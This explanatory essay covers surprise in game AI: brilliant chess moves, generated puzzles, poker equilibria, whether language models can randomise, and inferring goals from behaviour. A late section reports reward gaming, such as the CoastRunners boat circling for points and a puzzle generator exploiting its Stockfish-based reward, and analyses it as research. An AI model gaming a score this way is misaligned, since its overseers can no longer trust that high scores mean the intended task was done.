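A strong move is therefore not always a brilliant one, and it helps to know how a move's rating changes as the search gets longer. Brilliant moves tended to get low ratings when the search had covered only ten positions, but they ended up rated higher than the other moves. Maia rated them much lower than Leela did, even in the longer searches.

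Zaidi and Guerzhoy also altered the data so that Maia rated each move as a certain loss, and changed nothing else. This raised the network's brilliance score by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two-judge test predicts an increase, but this one is small, and it shows how the network scores moves rather than why people admire them.

The accuracy figures apply to an even mix of brilliant and other moves. The network recognised 71 per cent of the brilliant moves and correctly rejected 85 per cent of the others, so in an even mix, 83 per cent of the moves it picks are brilliant. If only one move in a hundred were brilliant, that share would fall below 5 per cent, because the 15 per cent of other moves that it wrongly labels brilliant would far outnumber the brilliant moves it finds. The network may also have learned the tastes of particular annotators. All 820 brilliant moves came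 from 158 users' collections, and the test moves were a random tenth of the same data.

### Scoring and generating chess puzzles

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) used a similar test to train a network. They looked for puzzles that were counter-intuitive, beautiful and novel, and required a single correct solution, so their working definition of creativity differs slightly from Boden's. The network first learned to generate positions by training on 4.4 million Lichess puzzles. The researchers then rewarded it for positions that passed two Stockfish tests.

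The first check is whether one move is much better than all the others. On a scale of winning chances from −1 to 1, the best move must score at least 0.5 higher than the second-best. If the second-best move leaves the game level, the best one must give an advantage worth about three pawns.

The second check measures surprise. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, write the score as a single formula:

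score = 0.8 × (critical depth / 50) − 0.1 × (value of captured piece / 9)

The critical depth is the search depth at which Stockfish first picks the move it ends up choosing. The second term lowers the score of captures, which players usually look at first. A queen is worth 9 and a pawn 1. A position counts as counter-intuitive if its score is above 0.1.

| Solution | Critical depth | Score | Counter-intuitive? |
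|---|---|---|---|
| Captures nothing | 6 | 0.096 | no |
| Captures nothing | 7 | 0.112 | yes |
| Captures a queen | 12 | 0.092 | no |
| Captures a queen | 13 | 0.108 | yes |

Feng and colleagues chose the weights using 84 example positions, of which they considered 39 counter-intuitive, and then tried several scores on 41 more. They measured how well each score ranked the counter-intuitive positions ahead of the rest, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The most obvious version of the two-judge test, the difference between Stockfish's shallow and deep ratings of the best move, reached only 0.32, compared with 0.74 for critical depth. Adding AlphaZero's initial assessments of the moves didn't improve the result. The researchers picked their final formula by its performance on those 41 positions, so 0.74 is probably a little too high.

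The checks favour sudden tactical blows over quiet improvements. Deep Blue's bishop move, one of the most famous in computer chess, would fail the first check because, by Stockfish's scores, it beats the greedy queen move by only 0.28 in winning chances.

About 0.03 per cent of positions from ordinary Lichess games pass both checks, compared with 2.1 per cent of Lichess puzzles. For the network's positions, the rate was 0.22 per cent after training on the puzzles and 2.5 per cent after the reward training.

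In some early attempts at reward training, the network found one position that passed and produced it repeatedly. In others, it filled the board with extra queens and knights, or let the defender give pointless checks, which made the position harder for Stockfish without making it more interesting to people. The researchers added rules about variety and the number of pieces, which reduced these problems but didn't eliminate them.

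The score predicts difficulty better than enjoyment. Across about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, it had a correlation of 0.34 with difficulty rating and only 0.02 with popularity.

Surprise and a single clear solution can also be hard to achieve together. Selkee and colleagues began with a network that produced positions with a unique solution 44 per cent of the time, and 0.9 per cent of those positions were counter-intuitive. One round of reward training raised the counter-intuitive share to 2.2 per cent, but the share with a unique solution fell to 38 per cent. Another round raised the share with a unique solution to 66 per cent, while the counter-intuitive share fell to 0.4 per cent.

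### What chess experts thought of the puzzles

Feng and colleagues asked eight strong players, rated 2000 to 2400 on Lichess, to judge ten puzzles from each of four sources without knowing the source. The players gave marks from 0 to 3.

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Network, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
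| Generated puzzles, chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

The generated puzzles beat the book puzzles only when experienced players had helped to choose them. Even then, the lead in creativity was 0.09, which is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.39. The researchers picked the book puzzles that scored highest on their own measure of counter-intuitiveness, so these weren't necessarily the best in the books. The generated puzzles that were chosen automatically are a fairer test of the network. They clearly beat ordinary Lichess puzzles for creativity and fun, but they didn't beat the book puzzles.

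Three well-known chess authors also reviewed a booklet of the chosen puzzles and rarely agreed on which were best (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*). All three praised one in which White gives check with a rook and leaves both rooks where Black can take them. After Black takes one, White quietly moves the queen down the edge of the board to the corner. Black takes the other rook, and the queen returns along the diagonal to start an unstoppable attack. Amatzia Avni, an expert on composed chess problems, said the rook move was certainly not the first he would consider.

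The reviewers also found some puzzles trivial or unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. Grandmaster Jonathan Levitt said the endgame positions were "not yet at a prize-winning level", though he saw the potential.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A move that surprises a strong player may follow from an idea the player could learn. If so, learning that idea should make similar moves less surprising. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025) tested this with four top grandmasters and ideas from AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess without human games.

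AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights for those numbers, which gives every position a score. To find a concept, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several that its search had rejected. They then looked for weights, with as many zeros as possible, that scored the preferred line higher at every step. They also ran the comparison in reverse to find concepts that a good plan avoids. They started only from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so the concepts were likely to be complex.

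The researchers tested whether each resulting concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions that used the concept. They kept a concept only if training on examples helped the earlier version choose the right move in new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

The researchers then filtered for novelty. They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns in the human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in every 100 candidates passed both filters.

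One surviving concept involved a bishop that could go straight to a good square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to e3. This apparently pointless detour provoked the black pawn to move to h6, which weakened the king's defences enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already knew how to provoke pawns with a bishop. The plan to follow this with a queen sacrifice that brings no immediate attack or win of material was potentially new.

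Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of correct answers.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
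| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. If the two sets were equally hard and every answer were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 4 per cent of the time. But the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. There were also too few puzzles for each concept to tell much about which concepts the players learned.

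The lack of a comparison group is a bigger weakness. A grandmaster who learned only that the answers tended to be odd might also have done better the second time. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less from those. They made no such comparison with the grandmasters. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, which the players often mentioned in the second test before choosing another.

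### New moves in professional Go

Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues (2023) used far more data in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, also in PNAS. They examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They measured quality by comparing the winning chances after the human's move with those after a superhuman program's choice, as estimated by that program. They counted a move as novel if it hadn't appeared before in the recorded games.

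Professionals' moves got significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Novel moves also became more common and became associated with better decisions. A random change of habits would normally make a professional's moves worse, so the novel moves had not simply become more random.

These figures don't distinguish moves that players found themselves from moves they copied from programs. A professional who copied a program's top-ranked move could be the first human on record to play it, so the move would count as new. The study also observed players over time instead of running an experiment, so although the programs are a plausible cause of the change, other changes in how professionals trained could have contributed.

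### When moves are too good for the player

Investigators of cheating in chess start with a forecast of how well someone with a given rating plays. Moves that are far better than the forecast may have come from an engine.

During the 2006 world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Veselin Topalov, Topalov's manager published figures showing how often Kramnik's moves matched those of the engine Fritz. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and strong chess player, tried to reproduce them. Regan (2012) recalls in the lecture *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* that he succeeded only for game 2, in which 29 of Kramnik's last 32 moves matched.

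Kramnik matched the engine on over 90 per cent of his 32 moves, but 21 of them were completely forced, so any competent player would have made them. In another five positions, several moves were equally good, so a match was weak evidence. This left an investigator with six informative moves. Kramnik matched the engine on four of them and made clear mistakes on the other two. Regan calls this result "indistinguishable from random".

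Suppose an honest grandmaster has a 60 per cent chance of matching the engine on any move. If all 32 moves counted equally, he would match at least 29 of them only about once in 7,300 tries. But he would match at least four out of six more than half the time. The apparent evidence of cheating came from applying the 60 per cent figure to moves that almost everyone would have found.

Regan later built a model that gives each move its own baseline. In its simplest form, a player's chance of choosing a move, divided by the chance of choosing the engine's favourite, is

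e^(−(d/s)^c)

Here d is how many pawns worse the move is. The number s is smaller for players who notice small differences, and c is larger for players who avoid blunders. Regan fitted both to the games of players at each rating level.

Suppose s is 0.1 and c is 0.5, both invented values, and there are nine alternatives to the best move, each 1.6 pawns worse. The player finds the best move 86 per cent of the time, so matching the engine's top move has a surprisal of only 0.2 bits. If there are instead four alternatives, each 0.025 pawns worse, the player finds the best move 29 per cent of the time. A match then has a surprisal of 1.8 bits and is about eight times stronger evidence that the player is copying the engine.

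Honest elite players can also match an engine because, as Ismail points out, they prepare with engines and already know many of the engines' top moves. Regan therefore left the first eight moves of each game out of the data he used to fit the model.

Regan also tested his method on a case with a confession. Cyril Marzolo admitted in 2012 to cheating on most moves in four of the nine games that Sébastien Feller played at the 2010 Chess Olympiad. Regan examined 71 moves from those four games. His model predicted that an honest player would match the engine Rybka on about 43 of them, and Feller matched it on 51. An honest player would match at least that many about once in 70 tries, so the result is barely significant. Feller may have used a different engine, which would have lowered the number of matches.

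The size of Feller's mistakes was more revealing. They were so small that an honest player would do as well only about once in 2,700 tries. His moves corresponded to a rating of 3240, compared with 2547 in the other five games.

A result with odds of thousands to one against it has to be judged against the number of players investigators check. Regan notes that among 20,000 performances, they should expect some honest players to match the engine more often than a cheat did. If 20 of those performances involved cheating, a test that caught half of them and wrongly flagged one honest performance in 2,000 would flag ten cheats and about ten honest players. A flagged player would then be about as likely to be innocent as guilty. Regan concludes that investigators must combine the statistics with other evidence.

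## Poker: when the best play is random

In games where players act in secret or hold hidden cards, being predictable can lose money. A chess player doesn't need to choose moves at random, because a good move stays good even if the opponent expects it.

The simplest example is matching pennies. Ruth and Sam each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal both coins together. Ruth wins £1 from Sam if they match, and Sam wins £1 from her if they don't. If she always shows heads, he shows tails and wins every round. A complicated pattern is no safer once he has worked it out. Even a slight preference costs her money. If she shows heads 60 per cent of the time, he can always show tails, win 60 per cent of the rounds and gain an average of 20p a round. But if she picks heads or tails at random with equal probability, he can only break even on average, even if he knows she is doing this.

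Ruth's 50:50 rule is a mixed strategy, a random choice with set probabilities. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails 50:50. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability, which is zero only at an equilibrium and grows with how much players could gain by switching to their best replies.

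The random player, the baseline for skill in chess, is therefore unbeatable at matching pennies in the long run, though it can't expect to win either. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, say the same of rock-paper-scissors. They add that in more complex two-player games, an equilibrium strategy profits whenever the opponent makes real mistakes.

### How often to bluff

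Suppose two poker players reach the last round of betting with 100 chips in the pot. One player, the bettor, has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The other, the caller, has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. The bettor can bet 100 chips, or bet nothing and compare hands. If she bets, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 100 of his own.

Let b be the share of her bets that are bluffs. When he calls a bluff, he wins the pot and her bet, 200 in total. When he calls a strong hand, he loses 100.

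value of calling = 200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100

Folding is worth zero, so he is indifferent between calling and folding when b is one third. If she bluffs more than that, he should always call, and if she bluffs less, he should always fold.

Let c be how often he calls. Her bluff wins 100 when he folds and loses 100 when he calls.

value of bluffing = 100(1 − c) − 100c = 100 − 200c

Giving up with a worthless hand is also worth zero, so bluffing and giving up are equally good for her when he calls half the time. She should bluff with every worthless hand if he calls less often than that, and never bluff if he calls more often.

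At equilibrium, her bluffs earn nothing on average, but they make her strong hands earn more because he now has to call some of them. The figures in the table apply when her hand is unbeatable half the time and he makes the best reply to her strategy.

| How she bets | His best reply | Her average winnings per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 50 |
| With every strong hand and no worthless ones | Always fold | 50 |
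| With every strong hand and half the worthless ones | Calling and folding are equally good | 75 |
| With three-quarters of her hands, ignoring her cards | Always call | 50 |

The strategies in the last two rows bet equally often, so an observer who can't see the cards finds their bets equally hard to predict. But the player who ignores her cards wins no more than if she never bet, because the extra 25 chips come from betting with the right hands.

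An observer can learn almost nothing from a single bluff about which of these players made it. The skilled player bets with half of her worthless hands and the careless one with three-quarters, so seeing one bluff raises the odds that the player is the careless one by a factor of only 1.5. To tell them apart, the observer needs to see many hands, including the strong ones that the careless player fails to bet. Facebook (2019), which developed a poker program with Carnegie Mellon University, notes that in poker, unlike in chess, the value of an action depends on how often the player chooses it.

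### How Pluribus learned to play

That program was Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards and shares up to five on the table. In each of the four betting rounds, players can bet any amount up to all their chips.

Pluribus learned without using any human games, starting with random play against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it went back over one player's decisions and calculated how much more or less the other actions would have won. It added these differences to a running total for each action, called that action's regret, and then chose actions with higher regret more often. If the copies fold too often, for example, bluffing builds up regret and Pluribus bluffs more, which makes calling more profitable. The calculation took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

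In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy from this method converges to an equilibrium. With six players, convergence isn't guaranteed and even an equilibrium strategy can lose, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well is its results.

To save memory, the strategy grouped similar situations, so Pluribus relied on it mainly in the first round of betting and searched for a better one after that. The kind of search that works in chess fails here, as Brown and Sandholm show with rock-paper-scissors. If a program assumes that its opponent will choose all three moves equally often, all its own moves look equally good, and it may always play rock. A real opponent would switch to paper. Pluribus therefore assumed that every player could choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. It also worked out how it would act with every hand it might hold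 and balanced its play across those hands before acting on the one it had.

### The matches against professionals

In the main experiment, 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker took turns playing, five at a time, against one copy of Pluribus. In the other experiment, one professional played against five copies. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played this format first, and Facebook later added a result for Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the world's best at this form of poker.

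Results are in big blinds (a compulsory bet, here 100 chips) per 100 hands. According to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), a strong professional usually wins around 5.

| Match | Hands | Margin in Pluribus's favour | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Five copies against Elias | 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Five copies against Ferguson | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
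| Five copies against Loeliger | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The usual 95 per cent range for the main result runs from about −0.1 to 9.7. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which checked only whether Pluribus was better. If it were only as good as the professionals, it would win by at least this much through luck about 3 per cent of the time. Together with the losses of Elias and Ferguson, this is good evidence that Pluribus was stronger than the professionals as a group, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain, and Loeliger may have been its equal.

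Some of Pluribus's bets broke with human convention. Professionals generally avoid "donk betting", ending one round with a call and opening the next with a bet, but Pluribus did it far more often. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Michael Gagliano, one of the 13, says that Pluribus made several plays "that humans simply are not making at all", especially in the size of its bets. Quartz reports that Pluribus made large bluffs and that Elias was trying to do the same. A bigger bet justifies bluffing more often. In the example above, a bet of 200 into the pot of 100 would raise the right share of bluffs from one third to two fifths.

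Like professionals, Pluribus also learned not to "limp", or just match the big blind instead of raising or folding, except from the small blind, where the player has already paid half that amount. It tried limping from other positions early in its training but gradually stopped.

Nobody measured how much the donk bets contributed to the wins. Brown and Sandholm's *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) says that, because of the luck in poker, testing even the program's main technical improvements separately would have taken too many resources. Elias thought the program's major strength was its use of mixed strategies, which he said most people can't carry out perfectly randomly.

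### Why poker takes thousands of hands

According to Facebook, top professionals commonly lose money over 10,000 hands through bad luck. Brown and Sandholm reduced the role of luck with a method described in *AIVAT* (2016).

Suppose Pluribus bluffs a quarter of the time in some situation and otherwise folds. A rough estimate values the bluff at 2 big blinds and the fold at zero, so the situation is worth 0.5 before the random draw. If Pluribus bluffs and wins 6, AIVAT scores the hand as 6 − 2 + 0.5 = 4.5. If it folds, AIVAT scores the hand as 0.5. If such bluffs win 6 on average, the long-run average is 1.5 with or without the correction, but the corrected scores vary less. A bad estimate makes the method less effective without favouring either side. AIVAT corrects for the deal of the cards in the same way, but it can't correct for the humans' decisions, because nobody knows their probabilities.

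Working back from the main experiment's standard error, AIVAT cuts the standard deviation of a single hand's result to about a third, from roughly 7.5 big blinds to about 2.5. Without the correction, a player with a true advantage of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would show a loss over 10,000 hands about one time in four. For the expected winnings to reach twice their standard error, the player would need about 90,000 hands, or 10,000 with AIVAT. At the 180 hands an hour that the professionals managed across four tables, 90,000 hands would take 500 hours. Even in two-player poker, testing Libratus, an earlier program, kept four professionals busy for 20 days, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

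In chess, which has no shuffled cards, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76. Without draws, that advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 11 games. A 10-point rating difference would take almost 5,000 games.

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) compared games by the spread of their players' ratings and found that poker involves about as much skill as chess would if a coin toss decided three games out of four. The coin tosses would lower the expected score from 0.76 to 0.565 and raise the number of games from 11 to about 230. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* likewise says that skill shows over about a hundred games, though a game in these comparisons is not a single hand.

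Researchers who test language models have to plan for the same difference. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran only 40 games per pair of models in chess, but 20,000 hands per pair in poker. They dealt each sequence of cards twice, with the players' seats swapped, so that both models got the same good and bad hands.

### Can language models toss a coin?

A language model generates text by randomly drawing each word, or part of a word, from a set of probabilities. This randomness does little to help it play a mixed strategy if it gives nearly all the probability to one answer, because it will then choose that answer almost every time, even at temperature 1.

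In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent. The models made each choice in a new conversation and could reason before answering. In one version they could also request random numbers. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a letter's stated probability and how often the model chose it.

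| Model | Without random numbers | With random numbers available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Chance alone would produce a gap of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others, so the models did about as well as possible when they had random numbers. Without random numbers, they nearly always chose the more likely letter. For example, when Haiku was told to pick a letter two times in three, it picked that letter every time.

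Showing the models their previous choices didn't make them random either. When told to choose 50:50 between two letters ten times in a row, five of the six models switched letters on 80 to 99 per cent of turns. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would do that in about 12 of 48. In matching pennies, an opponent who bet on a switch every time would easily beat such a player.

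Other studies found similar biases. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models simulated nearly fair coin tosses in one language but strongly favoured one side in another. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see the probability they gave each move. In some rounds, models with the extra training that turns them into assistants were more predictable than the original models were in any round.

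Foster also tested whether models choose the right probabilities in a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. One player could win up to eight times the basic prize for a match on one option. Raising that prize shouldn't change how often the player chooses the option. The equilibrium share stays at 50 per cent because it depends on the opponent's prizes. At the highest prize, the models chose the option 95 to 99.7 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment, people chose it 96 per cent of the time. Many of the replies Foster read contained a correct calculation of the equilibrium, followed by an argument for a single choice.

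Random numbers helped less here because some models often didn't use them. Gemma used them in only 7 per cent of decisions when the prizes were unequal. An opponent who knew the models' habits could still have earned about 4 to 14 per cent more than the equilibrium amount against four of the six models. A single fixed choice does no harm if the opponent can't predict it, but many people may use the same model, and an opponent can learn from one copy how to beat the others.

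### Language models at the poker table

*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, January 2025) reported that the language models it tested, including GPT-4, fell short of optimal poker but improved with specific training. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company that sells GTO Wizard AI, later had general models play 5,000 hands each against that program, which approximates equilibrium play in two-player hold'em. Their results include the AIVAT correction.

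| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16 ± 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20 ± 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30 ± 8 |
| Grok 4 | −60 ± 15 |
| A player that always folds when it can | −65 ± 3 |
| GPT-4 | −136 ± 26 |
| A player that acts at random | −285 ± 30 |

Although acting at random is perfect play in matching pennies, it loses badly in poker, where most of the skill lies in choosing actions that suit the cards. GPT-4 would have lost less by folding every hand. Models have improved on that in less than three years, so newer ones may well do better than those in the table.

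Gemini 3 Pro did better than Grok 4 against GTO Wizard AI, but their order reversed when they played other language models. In Game Arena's 900,000 hands, Grok 4 won 27 big blinds per 100 hands, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest chess rating of the ten models, lost 15. The two tests used different rules and prompts, which may explain part of the reversal. But Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, and its high average came from large wins over weak ones.

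The models' poker was also too predictable. Before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent would know when to fold. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it didn't take advantage of this. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses all three moves equally often. A professional who had studied the models' habits could probably win more from them than the table suggests.

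## Surprising actions that meet a different goal from the one intended

In chess, Go and poker, everyone agrees on what counts as success. Researchers who train an agent for a new task have to choose their own criterion, usually a score, which may reward something they didn't intend.

The best-known example is a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company assumed a high score would mean good racing. The company trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to more points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught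 fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

The agent failed at the race but scored higher than people. A boat steered at random would almost certainly have done badly at both racing and scoring, because it would rarely reach three targets at the right moment, let alone repeatedly.

The boat's circling surprised people who expected it to race, but anyone who had compared the points available in the lagoon with those along the course could have predicted it. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is meant to make learning easier by rewarding steps along the way. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best, and here they made circling earn more points than racing. A more capable learner would therefore have been more likely to circle.

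It is hard to choose a score that an agent can't raise by meeting a different goal from the one intended. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* considers an agent that can adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures of actions. If two scores don't rank all behaviours the same way, some change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other, unless one of the scores is the same for every behaviour.

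### Falling towers and a robot on its elbows

Researchers in digital evolution often get results like this. Their programs copy designs with random changes and keep the ones that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from the field.

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures, made of connected blocks, that could move across land. He scored each creature on its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. He solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

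The optimisation happened before the tower fell, when the program kept the taller designs over many generations. The fall itself shows no intelligence, since any tall object would do the same.

Another team built a large collection of gaits to help a six-legged robot recover quickly from damage. A program searched for the fastest gait for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

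Both results satisfied the scoring rule exactly. Lehman and colleagues blame the falling towers on a badly chosen score but call the elbow walk a legitimate solution. The difference is in what the researchers wanted, since Sims had no use for a creature that could only fall over, but a robot with damaged feet might need to walk on its elbows.

These stories don't show how often such surprises happen. The organisers chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and people had little reason to submit stories about programs that behaved as expected.

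### Working out the goal from the behaviour

An observer who doesn't know the scoring rule can try to infer it. Arbital suggests looking for a short description of the results of the agent's past actions. The observer can treat those results as a possible goal and predict that the agent will produce similar ones in future, even if she can't predict its next action.

Someone watching the boat would soon reject the explanation that it is trying to finish the race. Its behavior fits both "it collects points" and "it circles in this lagoon". Moving the three targets to another part of the course could show which is right. A boat that seeks points should follow the targets, while a boat with a fixed habit would keep circling in the empty water. OpenAI's post doesn't report a test like this. The score explains why training produced the circling, but the trained agent may have learned only a specific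 route.

Changing an agent's situation can reveal what it has actually learned. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were safe to eat and which were poisonous. Some networks did very well although they had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experiment had always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last been right. Judging by the results alone, an observer would have said that the networks recognised poison. Presenting the objects in random order removed the shortcut.

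A simple rule can also explain behaviour that looks purposeful. *Agents and Devices* (2018) uses probabilities to judge whether a path through a grid is better explained by an agent with a goal or a device that follows a fixed rule. One path looks purposeful until the observer notices that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains it. Each explanation also needs a starting probability, and *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) proposes assigning higher starting probabilities to simpler goals.

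In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to reach a goal square in a grid that it could see in full. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

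The researchers then removed the door and left the now useless key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. The description "it tries to reach the goal square" predicts the result very well but doesn't account for this pull towards keys. An observer might never have noticed the pull if every grid had had a door.

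Arghal and colleagues argue that observers should examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. They trained small networks to decode that activity and recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts the actions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this kind of inference. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in saying a system has a goal when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with predictions based on random choice. Yudkowsky's optimisation power, by contrast, is calculated from the outcome alone.

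In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. The mouse can tell which end has the cheese, and it goes either left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

The first step is to predict what a mouse that wanted cheese would do. Such a mouse could still make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues use a range of models, from one that chooses at random to one that always gets the cheese. For each level of success, they take the model whose choices are otherwise as random as possible. They then pick the model that best predicts the real mouse's choices. Here, that model gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8.

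The second step is to compare this model with random choice, which gives each direction a probability of 0.5. For each action, the measure takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and then averages over the mouse's actual behaviour:

MEG = 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
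| 100% | 1 bit |
| 0% | 1 bit |

The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69 instead of 0.28 and 1. The figure in bits is the average evidence that one choice provides for the cheese-seeking model over random choice. Twenty choices by the 80 per cent mouse typically provide 5.6 bits, which would multiply the odds in favour of the cheese-seeking model by about 47.

The last row is correct, though it may look wrong, because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as far from random as one that always finds it. A chess player who loses almost every game against a random opponent is also far from random. Anyone who wants to separate consistent failure from consistent success can give failure a minus sign.

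Going left or right makes no difference to whether a pinball reaches the bottom of the table, so its MEG for that outcome is zero. More generally, achieving an easier goal provides less evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind. They extended the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and the best possible behaviour's MEG for the stated goal fell as the goal region grew.

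When a program searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, however, the measure stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching those particular squares predicted its path better than the true goal did. An observer of the boat could make the same mistake and conclude that its only goal was to reach the three targets in the lagoon.

### Can some goal fit any behaviour?

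An observer who may choose any goal can always find one that fits an agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this objection precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

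The usual explanation for a chess champion who wins nearly every game is that she wants to win and plans well, but other explanations fit the same moves. She may want to lose and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would help her lose. She may want nothing and have a planning process that produces these moves regardless. Or she may want only to make exactly the moves she makes.

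Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out these alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the last two take little more space to describe than the behaviour itself, and no explanation that reproduces all of the behaviour can be much shorter. They expect a realistic account of a person's wishes and biases to be longer.

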